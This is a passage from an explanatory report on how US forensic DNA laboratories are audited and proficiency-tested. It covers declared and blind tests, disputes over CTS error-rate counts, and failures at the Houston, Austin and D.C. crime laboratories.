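| Lack of guidelines for interpreting mixtures | 4 |
| No check of procedures against a NIST-traceable standard | 3 |
| No documented qualifying test for a new method | 2 |

These counts are two decades old and describe only the laboratories in each group, so they don't give a current national error rate. Results also vary between laboratories. In a later audit, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found a laboratory in "material non-compliance" with the CODIS standards it reviewed, while another of its audits found a laboratory "generally in compliance".

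### Paperwork and peer review

A critic could conclude from that table that audits mostly check paperwork, and this is partly true. The FBI's standards require "objective proof" that a laboratory meets each rule, which usually means a document, and auditors do not retest the evidence. An audit can therefore miss a wrong result that was carefully recorded, and it may produce a finding over a missing form even when the result was correct.

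However, many of the records concern the science itself. Without guidelines for mixtures, two analysts may reach different conclusions from the same data. An inaccurate thermometer can hide a fault in the copying step. Auditors can also challenge a laboratory's scientific judgement. In 2015 an audit of the Washington, D.C., crime laboratory found its procedures for interpreting DNA data "insufficient or inadequate" (The Washington Times, 2015). The auditors ordered it to retrain staff, write new guidelines for mixtures and revalidate its test procedures.

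Audits are less likely to catch one analyst's occasional mistakes. In 2006, FBI auditors were reading three to five case files for each active analyst. If an analyst made a serious error in one case out of 20, and an auditor read five of that analyst's files at random, the chance that at least one contained an error would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and the auditor would still have to recognise it. The Inspector General's auditors instead drew at least 50 profiles at random from all those the laboratory had in the national database, including work by former staff and outside contractors.

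Somebody without experience of DNA testing would struggle to notice that a validation study had too few low-level mixtures, but auditors who are DNA scientists may have reasons to go easy on their peers. They belong to a small profession, the laboratory arranges its own audit, and the auditor's own laboratory may soon need auditors too. The 112 findings suggest that the auditors were willing to criticise their peers, although the total does not show whether they held back on the most serious problems.

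There is better evidence that auditors were inconsistent. In the 2006 survey, 83 of the 144 CODIS administrators commented on differences in how people interpreted the standards. Only 48% thought the FBI had trained auditors well enough to be consistent and thorough, while 35% thought it had not. The review process also produced inconsistent results. Auditors faulted six laboratories for not recording cleaning in the way the auditors expected. The review panel overturned the finding for the four laboratories that contested it, but the finding stood for the two that did not.

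The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended that the FBI formally track common findings, overturned findings and auditors' performance. The FBI has since published detailed guidance, now 109 pages long, to help auditors interpret each standard consistently. Under the FBI's 2019 procedures manual, the CODIS Unit does not keep the audit documents that laboratories submit. The laboratories keep them for their next auditors, so it is harder for anyone else to compare findings across the country or judge how well the audits work.

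## How routine proficiency tests work and what they can show

Auditors in the DNA scheme mostly read records, so they seldom learn whether an analyst's answers are right. Proficiency tests partly check this, because the outside provider that supplies the samples knows whose DNA is in each one. Some people have also used the results to estimate how often crime laboratories get DNA evidence wrong, but the tests are poorly suited to that.

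### What Standard 13 requires

Standard 13 of the FBI's Quality Assurance Standards covers analysts, technicians, people who only review others' work, and anyone else the technical leader chooses. Each must take an external test in each half of the calendar year, with four to eight months between tests. New analysts must take their first external test within eight months of qualifying, so they may handle real cases for some time before it.

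At least once a year, analysts must take a test in each DNA technology and with each testing kit they use, and must attempt all 20 core sites. The rule is looser for the laboratory steps. Under the FBI's guidance, for example, an analyst qualified in three ways of extracting DNA must extract DNA on a test once a year, but the laboratory can choose the method. Laboratories that divide casework between technicians and analysts may divide the test in the same way, as long as one analyst interprets the data and reports the result. The testing rules do not apply to fully automatic Rapid DNA systems.

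The test provider also needs accreditation that covers the particular test. The international standard ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for organisations that run proficiency tests. A2LA, which accredits crime laboratories, also accredits test providers under this standard. According to a paper published by the US Department of Justice, proficiency testing in its most complete form involves a laboratory, a test provider, and a body to accredit each of them, though the roles may overlap.

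These tests are declared, meaning analysts know they are being tested. The laboratory may not see the expected answers until all participants have finished.

The laboratory then grades its own staff. A test is satisfactory only if the profiles and conclusions contain no analytical errors. However, the FBI lets the laboratory judge a reported profile against either the consensus of participants or its own interpretation guidelines, and an "uninterpretable" result is acceptable if the guidelines allow it. Suppose a stain contains a faint trace of a second person's DNA. An analyst whose laboratory sets a high threshold may report only the main contributor, while an analyst at a laboratory with a lower threshold reports both, and both analysts can pass. In such cases the test shows that analysts followed their laboratory's rules, but validation studies are needed to assess the rules themselves.

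Staff must document every discrepancy, including clerical errors, and handle the more serious ones through the laboratory's corrective action procedure. The FBI tells laboratories to start investigating without waiting for a query from their accreditor. Anyone who needs retraining must pass a practical test before returning to casework. Standard 13 does not set a number of failures after which an analyst must stop work.

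### One test from the provider to the summary report

Collaborative Testing Services (CTS), a commercial company, is the only proficiency test provider that publishes its results openly, according to *Summarized Information from Publicly Accessible Validation Studies, Proficiency Test Results* (Butler, 2024), which supplements a NIST review of DNA mixture interpretation.

CTS's test 24-5702, issued in 2024, came with a mock crime story and four samples. Items 1 and 2 were known samples from the "victim" and the "suspect". Item 3 was blood from one person, and Item 4 was a mixture of equal parts blood and semen. CTS mixes such samples by volume and dries them before shipping. Equal volumes may contain different amounts of DNA because the number of cells varies from donor to donor.

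A few laboratories try out each CTS test before its general release, and their results help establish the expected answers. They may count the trial as one of their two tests for the year only if they submit their results again in the general round.

The NYC Office of Chief Medical Examiner's *Proficiency Testing Program* (2024) sets out how the city's DNA laboratory handles proficiency tests. Quality staff schedule the tests before the year begins. Analysts follow their usual procedures, with some exceptions to satisfy the FBI. For example, a mixture that might be only partially tested in a real case is tested at the full set of sites. People working on the same test should not discuss their results unless they are paired on it. The analyst writes a report and fills in the provider's form, and a reviewer checks both before the analyst submits the answers.

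On the form, participants enter the profiles and state whether the victim and the suspect could each have contributed to Item 3 and Item 4. For each of these four comparisons, they can answer yes, no, inconclusive or no interpretation. CTS does not ask how strong the evidence is. Its summary report describes how the manufacturer made the samples, lists the answers under anonymous codes, and gives the consensus, which requires at least 10 participants. In New York, a member of the quality staff then grades the tests and notifies ANAB, the laboratory's accreditor, within about 30 days if anyone missed an expected result.

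The 742 participants in test 24-5702 gave 23 wrong answers. Five were false negatives, which excluded someone whose DNA was present, and 18 were false positives, which included someone whose DNA was absent. Butler found that 17 of the false positives came from participants who had tested mitochondrial DNA. People inherit this DNA only from their mothers, and it distinguishes between individuals much less well than the short tandem repeats in a standard profile. The relevant samples in this test had indistinguishable mitochondrial DNA, so participants who relied on it had good reason to say that the victim could have contributed to Item 3.

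The remaining false positive came from a participant who used standard profiling and linked the suspect to Item 4. The profiles on the form appear correct, so Butler suspects a copying error, but the summary report lacks the detail to confirm or rule this out. Counting every wrong answer gives an error rate of 23 in 2,968 possible responses, or 0.77%. Without the 17 wrong mitochondrial results, the rate falls to 0.20%.

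### The dispute over the error count

NIST's draft mixture review, published in June 2021, counted 80 false negatives and 18 false positives in 110,408 possible responses across 69 rounds of CTS tests, or about one wrong answer in 1,100. The draft also reported that more participants were using probabilistic genotyping software, which calculates how much more probable the DNA data would be if a particular person had contributed to the sample than if that person had not (the likelihood ratio).

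Bille, Coble and colleagues (2022) replied in *Study of CTS DNA Proficiency Tests with Regard to DNA Mixture Interpretation* because readers might infer that the software had contributed to the errors. They searched the summary reports from 2018 to 2021 for answers that differed from the consensus, and looked for a probable cause in the participants' profiles and comments. They list probable causes for 47 answers.

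| Probable cause | Answers |
|---|---|
| Mitochondrial testing detected only the blood in a mixture of blood and semen | 19 |
| Laboratory reported only the male part of a semen stain | 15 |
| Participant apparently ticked the wrong box | 5 |
| Victim's part of the mixture was too weak to compare | 4 |
| Profiles disagreed with the consensus for no obvious reason | 2 |
| Possible contamination | 1 |
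| Apparent sample switch | 1 |

Bille and colleagues concluded that none of the wrong answers came from how participants interpreted mixtures. They also found no false positives among participants who reported using probabilistic genotyping. This second finding is weaker than it sounds, because participants don't have to say whether they used the software, and some laboratories that own it don't use it to decide whether to include a person. John Buckleton, a co-author, also helped develop STRmix, a widely used probabilistic genotyping program.

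The table shows that the draft's count combined very different kinds of cases. In 38 of the 47, the cause was a limit of the method, a weak sample or a reporting convention. The other nine are more worrying. Bille and colleagues call switched samples, contamination and misreported results serious errors, but argue that the technical review in routine casework would probably catch them. Yet laboratories such as New York's already review test answers before submitting them. If any of the nine came from such a laboratory, a reviewer had already missed the error.

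The draft's denominator also has problems. NIST multiplied 27,602 participants by two evidence samples and two known people to get the number of answers participants could have given. Some participants answered "inconclusive" or gave no answer, and including those cases makes the error rate lower than it would be among definite answers.

In addition, a false positive is possible only when the person's DNA is absent, and a false negative only when it is present. If, for example, the DNA was absent in half of the comparisons, the false positive rate would be 18 in 55,204, twice the rate of 18 in 110,408.

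The responses are also not independent. One swapped tube can produce several wrong answers, and the same person may appear in many rounds. Not all participants are working crime laboratory analysts, because anyone can buy the tests, including for training or research. So although 110,408 is the correct product of three numbers, it is a poor basis for claiming that the error rate is high or low.

NIST accepts much of this in its final version. That version covers more tests, 109 rounds between 2013 and 2024, and counts 121 false negatives (0.069%) and 44 false positives (0.025%) in 175,932 possible responses. Butler warns that using these rates without further details would be inappropriate, and the summary reports often lack those details. Thirty of the 165 errors seem to come from mitochondrial testing in just two rounds. Butler also removed the column showing how many participants used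 probabilistic genotyping, so that readers would not take the counts as evidence about the software.

### Easy samples and hard mixtures

Even a perfect count would measure performance only on the samples that CTS sent out. In these 109 rounds, the evidence samples contained DNA from one or two people, usually in equal parts when there were two. Casework can involve three or more people, unequal shares and very little DNA. CTS also sells tests that resemble casework more closely, but far fewer people take them.

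In one series, participants receive finished charts of DNA peaks and only have to interpret them. The 22 rounds from 2013 to 2024 had 630 participants, who gave three false inclusions, 15 false exclusions and 156 inconclusive answers in 2,520 possible responses. All 15 false exclusions and 141 of the inconclusive answers involved mixtures of DNA from three people.

Most of the false exclusions came from one comparison in 2022, in which the suspect's DNA was present in a three-person mixture with a ratio of 1:3:1. Of the 35 participants, 13 wrongly excluded the suspect, 11 called the result inconclusive, and only 11 gave the expected answer. The average false exclusion rate over the whole series is 0.6%, which obscures how many participants got this comparison wrong: more than a third.

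CTS added tests for users of probabilistic genotyping in 2022. The first four rounds produced no false inclusions and 10 false exclusions in 808 possible responses. Seven of the 10 came from a single comparison between the suspect and a four-person mixture, which 62 participants attempted.

NIST had already tried harder material in its own studies, which compared laboratories rather than grading individual analysts. In the 2005 study MIX05, 69 laboratories interpreted the same charts from four mock sexual assault cases, each with a mixture of two people's DNA. For one case, the laboratories' figures for the strength of the evidence ranged from about 10⁵ to 10¹⁵. A yes-or-no test would not reveal this disagreement, because laboratories at both ends of the range would say the suspect could have contributed.

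NIST's MIX13 study in 2013 involved 108 laboratories and five cases with two, three or four contributors. In the hardest case, a mock bank robbery with a four-person mixture, 74 of the laboratories included a person whose DNA was not there. NIST had made the case difficult on purpose, and many laboratories have since adopted probabilistic genotyping, so the result is a poor guide to current error rates. It does show the danger of scoring by consensus, which would have marked the laboratories that excluded this person as wrong. CTS tests have some protection against this because the manufacturer knows whose blood went into each sample.

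*DNA Mixture Study* (Rogers, Aranda and colleagues, 2018), conducted for the Defense Forensic Science Center, a US military laboratory, measured differences between individual examiners. The researchers gave examiners data files from six mixtures and asked them to work out each contributor's profile.

| Mixture | People | Ratio | One contributor's profile supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3:1 | No |
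| 2 | 2 | 2:1 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 3.5:1 | No |
| 4 | 2 | 4:1 | No |
| 5 | 3 | 4:1:1 | Yes |
| 6 | 3 | 1:1:1 | No |

Every examiner received two scores for each mixture. The accuracy score was the share of the contributors' true DNA versions that the examiner identified, out of 60 for a two-person mixture and 90 for a three-person one. The precision score measured how far the examiner had narrowed down the possible pairs at each site. An examiner who was sure of the wrong pair could score high on precision and low on accuracy.

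Rogers and colleagues designed Mixture 1 as the easy case, with clear peaks and DNA from two people in unequal amounts. Even so, median accuracy scores at six local laboratories that used the same kit ranged from under 0.5 to over 0.8. At one of these laboratories, eight examiners, who should have shared training and written rules, agreed closely about the main contributor but not about the minor one. Some declared the minor profile uninterpretable at many DNA sites, while others identified it correctly. The variation was greater for the more complex mixtures.

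The low scores in this study show lost information, since one examiner may send investigators a usable profile while another with the same data sends nothing. A low score does not necessarily mean that the examiner would have accused the wrong person. An examiner who declines to interpret a faint profile loses points but makes no false statement, and working out a complete profile is harder than saying whether a known suspect could have contributed DNA.

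The laboratories that drew the narrowest conclusions were also usually the most accurate, so the cautious laboratories were not simply leaving out detail to make fewer mistakes. Better training could therefore improve both accuracy and precision.

Demanding tests are scarce in the UK as well as the United States. The UK's Forensic Science Regulator (2020) wrote that few tests available there examined the detailed interpretation of DNA evidence, including mixtures with very small amounts of DNA.

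### How much a clean record can prove

If an analyst has the same chance, p, of giving a wrong answer on every test comparison, and the answers are independent, the chance of getting all n answers right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, which statisticians call a 95% upper bound. It is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

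An analyst who takes two CTS tests a year, with four comparisons in each, gives 40 answers in five years. If all are correct, the upper bound on the analyst's error rate is about 3/40, or 7.5%. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests can't establish that. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 correct answers, or more than 37 years of testing, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000.

The table shows the chance that analysts with various error rates would get every answer right.

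| True error rate per answer | Chance of 10 correct answers | Chance of 40 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 67% |
| 5% | 60% | 13% |
| 10% | 35% | 1.5% |
| 25% | 6% | Less than 0.01% |

An analyst who gets a quarter of the answers wrong will almost certainly fail within five years, and probably much sooner. An analyst with a 1% error rate has about a two-in-three chance of keeping a clean record over the same period. If that analyst made errors at the same rate in casework and handled 100 comparisons a year, an average of one a year would be wrong.

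Combining many analysts' results lowers the upper bound only on their average error rate. If 50 analysts each give eight correct answers in a year, their 400 answers give an upper bound of 0.75%, but the group could still include one very poor analyst and 49 excellent ones. If all 50 analyse copies of the same four samples, the results also provide little evidence about how they would do on other kinds of sample.

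The probabilistic genotyping tests produced no false inclusions in 808 responses. Butler lists this as a rate below 0.12%, or one in 808, but the 95% upper bound is three times as high, at 0.37%. The bound would be higher still if it excluded comparisons in which the person's DNA was present, since these could not have produced a false inclusion.

These calculations also assume that people work on tests as they do on cases. The Forensic Science Regulator describes a drug-testing laboratory where staff did not. To measure the amount of a drug in a case sample, they normally averaged two analyses. For proficiency tests, they ran three analyses on each of two occasions and averaged all six results. They also repeated the screening for drugs, and the most experienced technician always did the measurements.

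Both habits began as responses to earlier failures. After the laboratory missed a drug on a test, staff started repeating the screening. After a junior technician reported a wrong amount, managers gave that work to a senior one. The laboratory's test results improved, but casework did not get the same extra care. Tests disguised as casework would make this special treatment much harder.

Butler quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Koehler, who says that current proficiency tests "are not well-designed to assess error rates in realistic settings". Analysts know about the test, and Koehler adds that the samples are often pristine and that participants may get help from colleagues. These features would tend to make error rates look lower than they are in casework. Other factors raise the published rates, such as mistakes on an unfamiliar form and the mitochondrial results that CTS counts as wrong.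 Nobody can correct for all of these effects without knowing how large each one is, so the error rate in real cases could be higher or lower than the published rates.

Routine tests are more useful for finding faults and prompting repairs. In casework, a laboratory may never learn that somebody switched two tubes. On a test it will find out, because the expected profiles are known, and staff can then investigate how the switch happened and whether the same mistake could have affected real samples handled at the time. Even one wrong answer can justify this investigation, though it is far too little to estimate an error rate from. The repair helps only if the laboratory changes how it handles real cases, which the drug-testing laboratory failed to do.

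Some laboratories also check casework directly. Each month, staff at the NYC Office of Chief Medical Examiner retest at least two known samples from cases completed within the past year and compare the results. They also re-examine about a quarter of the sexual assault kits that contain clothing and in which the first analyst found neither male DNA nor biological stains on the clothes. Analysts who had no part in the original work do this second examination, so they can catch missed evidence before the laboratory releases its report. But they follow the same procedures as the first analyst, so a flaw in those procedures could lead them to miss the same evidence.

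## Blind proficiency tests

Disguising a proficiency test as casework makes it harder for a laboratory to give the test special treatment. A disguised test can also check parts of the job that declared tests usually leave out, such as deciding which stains on a pair of trousers to examine. Congress took an interest in blind tests for DNA laboratories in 1994, but no national programme followed.

### The question Congress asked

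The DNA Identification Act describes a blind external test as one that comes through another agency and "appears to the analysts to involve routine evidence". According to the U.S. Code, the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the Justice Department's research agency, was to report either that it had arranged for a national programme to start within two years, that one was already available to laboratories, or that blind testing was not feasible. Congress set aside up to $250,000 for the work.

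Congress was stricter with the FBI. It gave the Director a year to arrange periodic blind tests of the bureau's laboratory and required the Director to report the results to Congress annually for five years. Maryland's statute, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Proficiency testing*, calls for external tests of the state's Crime Laboratory and its DNA analysts at least every 180 days, including at least one blind test. Elsewhere, laboratories could choose between open and blind external tests under the FBI's early *Standards for Forensic DNA Testing Labs*.

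Part of the case for blind tests was a mistaken claim, made in testimony to Congress in 1991, that medical laboratories already had to take them. They had no such requirement, according to Peterson and Gaensslen's *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing* (2001). Medical laboratories take declared tests and must attest that they gave the samples no special treatment. The National Commission on Forensic Science, a federal advisory body, repeated the mistake in a 2016 draft paper, *Optimizing Human Performance in Crime Laboratories through Testing and Feedback*.

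### Four ways to test blind

NIJ had no existing blind testing programme to cite, so it paid Peterson and Gaensslen, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, to study whether one was feasible. A 20-person panel that included most of the DNA Advisory Board advised them. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel prize-winning geneticist, chaired the panel.

The researchers compared four models, which they also described in a journal article, *The feasibility of external blind DNA proficiency testing. I. Background and findings* (2003).

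| Model | How the test works | Who in the DNA laboratory knows |
|---|---|---|
| Police submission | A police agency submits an invented case | Nobody |
| Partner laboratory | A laboratory that does no DNA typing forwards evidence from an invented case | Nobody |
| Blind analyst | A manager helps to slip a test into the casework | The manager, but not the analyst |
| Random reanalysis | An auditor picks a finished case, reviews the work and may have the evidence retested | Nobody, until the auditor picks the case |

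They set out to try the police and partner-laboratory models. Research ethics required the laboratories' consent, so each one agreed in advance to a possible test, without knowing whether or when it would arrive. The 39 laboratories that agreed in the first round may have been more confident in their work than those that declined.

### Building a blind test

One of the invented cases concerned an assault in which the attacker was hurt. His blood got on his own shirt pocket, and the victim tore the pocket off and gave it to the police. A case like this took several steps to prepare:

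1. **Find a police agency willing to help.** The agency had to be one that normally sent evidence to the laboratory, and its officers had to deceive people they worked with. Some agencies refused because the paperwork might break rules against false official statements. Others said they trusted the laboratory and saw no reason to test it.
2. **Plan a plausible case.** The researchers asked the police what a typical case contained, who marked the packages and which forms went with them. They invented names and birth dates, and chose an offence date that fitted the usual delay. They kept the number of items small, since every extra item was another chance to make a mistake that gave the test away.
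3. **Make the evidence.** Volunteers bought clothes, then wore and washed them so that they looked used. Other volunteers gave blood or other samples. A manufacturer prepared the evidence and sent duplicates to reference laboratories, which would help to show whether a wrong answer came from the tested laboratory or from a badly made sample.
4. **Keep up the story.** In the assault case, the police submitted the pocket first and the suspect's blood about a month later, as if it had taken time to find him.
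5. **Reveal the test and remove the profiles.** Once the laboratory had reported its results, the researchers told it about the test and shared the reference results. The laboratory then had to delete the test's DNA profiles from every database and certify that it had done so. It could keep the paper records, because the panel worried that destroying them would leave gaps in the chain of custody.

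The assault case failed at the fourth step. When the laboratory got to the case, it asked for a sample of the victim's blood. The police disputed the request and did not tell the researchers, who learned of it only months later and abandoned the test. A blind test of an AI evaluator would also need a partner, probably the developer that supplies the model, to maintain the cover story.

Database entries need particular care because a forgotten test profile could link a donor to a crime that never happened. The researchers warned their donors of this small risk. They also used the database to test the matching system, by planting the same man's DNA in cases in different jurisdictions. CODIS found one of the two planned matches but not the other, partly because one laboratory had already deleted its profile. A national programme would need many donors, because laboratories would soon recognise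 the tests if the same man's DNA kept turning up in unrelated cases.

### Fifteen tests and a recommendation to wait

The researchers set up 15 tests, 11 through police agencies and four through partner laboratories. The assault case and one of the two tests sent to the FBI Laboratory were never completed. In the other 13, the laboratory correctly included or excluded the possible source of the DNA. In the last five tests, analysts had to choose among several bloodstains on the victim's trousers, most of them the victim's own, and all five laboratories found the suspect's blood.

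The thirteen correct results are better evidence that blind testing can be done than that errors are rare. With so few results, the error rate could be as high as about 21% per case, by the method used earlier for declared tests.

One laboratory recognised its test after an examiner noticed that the times on some packages differed slightly and that the microscope slides had been smeared in a way that was unusual locally. A supervisor sent the case on without comment, so the DNA analysts still didn't know it was a test. In another city, a police officer told the laboratory's director about the plan. The researchers went ahead after the police department renewed its offer to help, and the test still went undetected because the laboratory's managers assumed it had gone elsewhere.

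Blind test results took between 25 days and more than 16 months. Invented cases have to be minor, because analysts would expect to have seen a notorious crime in the news. Laboratories put minor cases at the back of the queue, so a blind test may reveal a fault only after the fault has affected many months of real work.

Peterson and Gaensslen put the cost of a blind test at about $3,500, including seven days of staff time. One test a year at each of 150 laboratories would cost about $535,000, with estimates ranging from $220,000 to $1.51 million. Each blind test would cost 7 to 50 times as much as a declared one. Even the highest annual estimate is less than 2% of what Congress later provided in an average year for DNA backlogs and laboratory capacity, based on James's total. The logistics were harder, because someone would have to make about 150 site visits a year and could not rely on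 police agencies to cooperate.

The panel disagreed about whether blind tests were worth the effort. Some members saw little evidence of a serious problem in DNA laboratories and feared that the tests would take money from other quality work. Others thought no other method could provide the same information. The panel decided that "feasible" had to mean practicable as well as possible, and concluded that none of the three models using invented cases met that standard. It recommended giving accreditation and the new quality standards time to work, developing stricter outside audits of cases, and deferring blind tests until the effects were clearer.

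This position was reasonable when the standards were new, but the panel set no date for reconsidering it. The FBI's standards still allow laboratories to meet the proficiency testing requirement with only declared tests.

The panel was more interested in random reanalysis, which needs no invented evidence. In a survey, more than 90% of laboratories kept the original specimen, the extracted DNA or both. But most did not keep whole items of evidence, so an auditor could recheck the DNA result but might not discover that the first analyst had overlooked a stain. Laboratories said that most retests agreed with their reports. Three of the six defence lawyers who replied to a separate survey had seen a retest disagree. Lawyers probably order retests mainly when they already doubt a result, so neither group's answers give a reliable error rate.

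### Blind and declared results compared

The panel's dispute depends partly on whether people do better when they know they are being tested. Peterson and Gaensslen reviewed the evidence from medical and drug-testing laboratories, where the difference was sometimes very large.

| Tests | Correct when declared | Correct when blind |
|---|---|---|
| Urine drug tests in federal surveys, 1973–1980 | 100% | 36–60% |
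| Urine drug tests in a clinical chemistry programme, 1987 and 1989 | 99.2% | 97% |
| HIV tests for the US Army, published in 1988 | 100% | 99.6% |

The gap was smaller in the later studies, perhaps because technology and laboratory standards had improved. But averages can hide weak laboratories. In a 1996 study of blood lead tests, most of the 22 laboratories did about as well on both kinds of test, but six scored above the 80% pass mark on declared samples and below it on blind ones. Two of the six scored more than 35 percentage points lower on the blind samples.

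Most of the additional errors were false negatives, probably because laboratories used cheaper, less sensitive methods on samples they thought were routine. They may also have searched harder for small traces of drugs when they knew they were being tested. Some of those traces were below the level a laboratory would normally report, so missing them in a blind test was not always a mistake.

Blind tests also revealed problems outside the analysis. One hospital laboratory did equally well on blind and declared samples, but its blind tests exposed lost reports, misidentified specimens and tests that a doctor had ordered but the laboratory had not run.

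Peterson and Gaensslen found no strong evidence either way for DNA laboratories. If those laboratories follow the same pattern, blind tests would mostly expose missed evidence, such as a weak second contributor to a stain.

### The Houston programme

The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public crime laboratory in Texas, began blind testing in 2015 and has since extended it to DNA. Its quality staff make the test cases and know the expected answers. From 2015 to 2018 they submitted 973 blind samples in several disciplines. Analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests, or about 5% of those submitted. Some analysts may also have suspected other tests without saying so.

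The laboratory can run so many tests because case managers deal with the police and pass the evidence to analysts, who don't normally talk to detectives. A test therefore has to fool only the analyst, and no police officer has to keep up a story for months. Laboratories can also adopt case managers to stop irrelevant details about a suspect from influencing an analyst's judgement, and the National Commission on Forensic Science regarded easier blind testing as a useful side effect.

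*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, an article in the Houston Law Review, reports that the centre built its programme without a substantial budget increase, and argues that this disproves the old assumption that blind testing is not feasible in forensic science. The argument is convincing for large laboratories, but the article concedes that smaller ones without a separate quality division would struggle to copy the programme. Houston's tests are also less independent than those Congress had in mind, because the laboratory makes and marks them itself.

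According to the article, the results should provide error rates for each discipline, which judges could use when deciding whether to admit forensic evidence. Blind tests are a more plausible source of these rates than declared tests, provided the test cases are as difficult as real ones. But several hundred samples divided among many disciplines and analysts may provide little information about one analyst's work on DNA mixtures.

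The centre has made at least one mistake in running the programme, accidentally uploading two blind-test DNA profiles to CODIS. It reported the error itself to the Texas Forensic Science Commission (2025), a state oversight body, which considered the report in April 2025 and took no further action after reviewing the cause and the corrections. The case shows why removing profiles afterwards is a weaker safeguard than blocking them from the start. Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Packet* (2026) reports that the programme was still running in late 2025 and that quality staff told the board September and October had both "exceeded expectations".

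### Why blind testing remains rare

In a 2014 survey, 98% of forensic laboratories reported some kind of proficiency testing, but only 10% did blind tests. That share had not changed in a decade, according to CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics. The survey covered forensic laboratories in general, so the figure for DNA work alone could differ.

CSAFE invited laboratory directors and quality managers to discuss the problem in November 2018. They came from seven laboratory systems in the eastern United States and from Houston. Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards (2020), in *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories*, drew eight obstacles from the discussion, some logistical and some cultural. Many participants had never run a blind test, so part of the list reflects what they expected to go wrong. Four of the obstacles also came up in the Illinois study or in Houston,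 which suggests some remedies:

- **Realistic cases and paperwork.** Houston studied how evidence reached each section before it designed any tests. The National Commission on Forensic Science suggested that laboratories share test materials and that government help to pay for them. Sharing is easier for fingerprint images, which laboratories can send electronically, than for bloodstained clothing.
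- **Results that escape as real ones.** A police force might act on a report about an invented suspect. In the Illinois study, laboratories had to delete the test records or label them clearly, and the police agency knew that the case was invented.
- **Cost.** Case managers remove much of the expense of deceiving a whole laboratory. Random reanalysis avoids the cost of making evidence.
- **What to measure and report.** Peterson and Gaensslen wanted the criteria settled in advance, with a late report counted separately from a wrong conclusion. Otherwise a published failure rate could mix harmless delays with false matches.

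Britain avoided some of these problems. The Home Office's forensic laboratories ran blind tests for years. A special unit prepared the cases, and police forces came to cooperate fully. However, the unit had only about eight laboratories to test, compared with some 150 in the United States. In Australia and New Zealand, ANZPAA's *Double Blind System Testing* gives laboratories a model framework for preparing and submitting such tests.

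Analysts may resist blind tests less than managers fear. *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners*, a survey of 338 fingerprint examiners, found no particularly strong feelings about blind tests. Examiners whose laboratories used the tests viewed them more favourably than other examiners did. Experience with the tests may have improved their views, or laboratories with willing staff may have been more likely to adopt them.

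A deeper disagreement is about how hard the tests should be. The National Commission on Forensic Science argued that some must be hard enough to cause errors, because a laboratory can't learn the limits of its methods from tests that everyone passes. But the president of CTS, a provider of declared tests, told the commission that he had been under commercial pressure to make tests easier.

Peterson and Gaensslen accepted that very hard tests could be useful for training, but opposed using them to judge proficiency. Experts might not agree on the right answer, and lawyers could use failures to discredit a laboratory's routine work. Publishing the results of hard and routine tests separately would reduce that risk. However, a laboratory that volunteered for the hard tests would still give defence lawyers material that its competitors had avoided creating.

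## Failures in DNA laboratories under the scheme

Each check in the DNA scheme should stop some kinds of bad work. Six documented failures at five laboratories show how the checks have performed. Two of the failures, in Houston and at the FBI, happened before federal law required accreditation, and the other four came to light afterwards. The causes were incompetence, unsound methods, deliberate shortcuts and management pressure, often combined.

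### Incompetence and unsound methods

Houston hired Michael Bromwich, a former Justice Department inspector, to investigate its police laboratory. His team reviewed more than 1,100 DNA cases from 1987 to 2002 and found "severe and pervasive problems" in more than two dozen, including three death penalty cases, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Texas Review Finds Severe and Pervasive Problems in DNA Testing*. One cause was inadequate training. By May 2006 the investigators had serious doubts about 43 DNA cases and 50 cases of older blood-typing work, according to the center's *Official Report Reveals Misconduct by Texas Crime Lab in Death Penalty Case*. Bromwich's final report covered more than 3,500 cases from across the laboratory and described hundreds as mishandled, according to an AP story quoted in Grits for Breakfast's *Inspector* (2007). He recommended that a special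 master, an independent official, review some of them.

Accreditation was already compulsory when Austin's police laboratory failed. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General audited the laboratory's participation in CODIS in 2010. The Texas Tribune's *DNA Crime Lab Gets Clean Bill Of Health* (2010) reports that an outside audit cleared the laboratory that same year, after a former employee alleged misconduct.

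The Texas Forensic Science Commission later suggested that analysts had been using scientifically unsupported methods since 2010, according to a Texas Tribune article quoted by Grits for Breakfast (2016). A senior scientist had lost her job in 2012 after filing a complaint. The laboratory kept passing its audits, and the commission stepped in only after staff defended the methods, according to the Austin Monitor's *Austin's crime lab failure points to national crisis* (2017).

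The commission's auditors visited in May and June 2016. They found too few staff, poor training and policies that were "neither scientifically valid nor supported by the forensic DNA community", according to Reason's *Austin Police Botch Nearly 1,400 DNA Cases*. The laboratory closed, and almost 1,400 cases came into doubt. CAPDS (2016), a defence lawyers' organisation, described contamination problems. In one instance, the laboratory claimed to have found a victim's DNA on a swab from an innocent man.

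The District of Columbia's laboratory was externally audited against the FBI's standards in 2013 and 2014. In early 2015 federal prosecutors reported numerous errors in its DNA analyses, and the mayor ordered a special audit by the accreditor ANAB. Hughes and Sobieralski reviewed the laboratory's old and new procedures for DNA mixtures, along with finished cases, for that audit (*Surveillance and Remote Surveillance Audit*, 2015). ANAB concluded that the analysts "were not competent" and ordered the laboratory to suspend DNA casework, according to *National Accreditation Board Suspends All DNA Testing at D.C. Crime Lab* (Alexander, 2015). The laboratory retrained its analysts and adopted the interpretation software STRmix. ANAB cleared it to resume casework in February 2016, almost ten months after the audit (ANAB, 2016).

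In both cities, auditors investigating a suspected problem found faults that routine audits had missed. A routine auditor can confirm that analysts follow the written procedure without noticing that the procedure is unsound. In August 2017 the Texas commission asked an ANAB vice president how the Austin lab had kept passing audits, the Austin Monitor reported.

### Deliberate shortcuts

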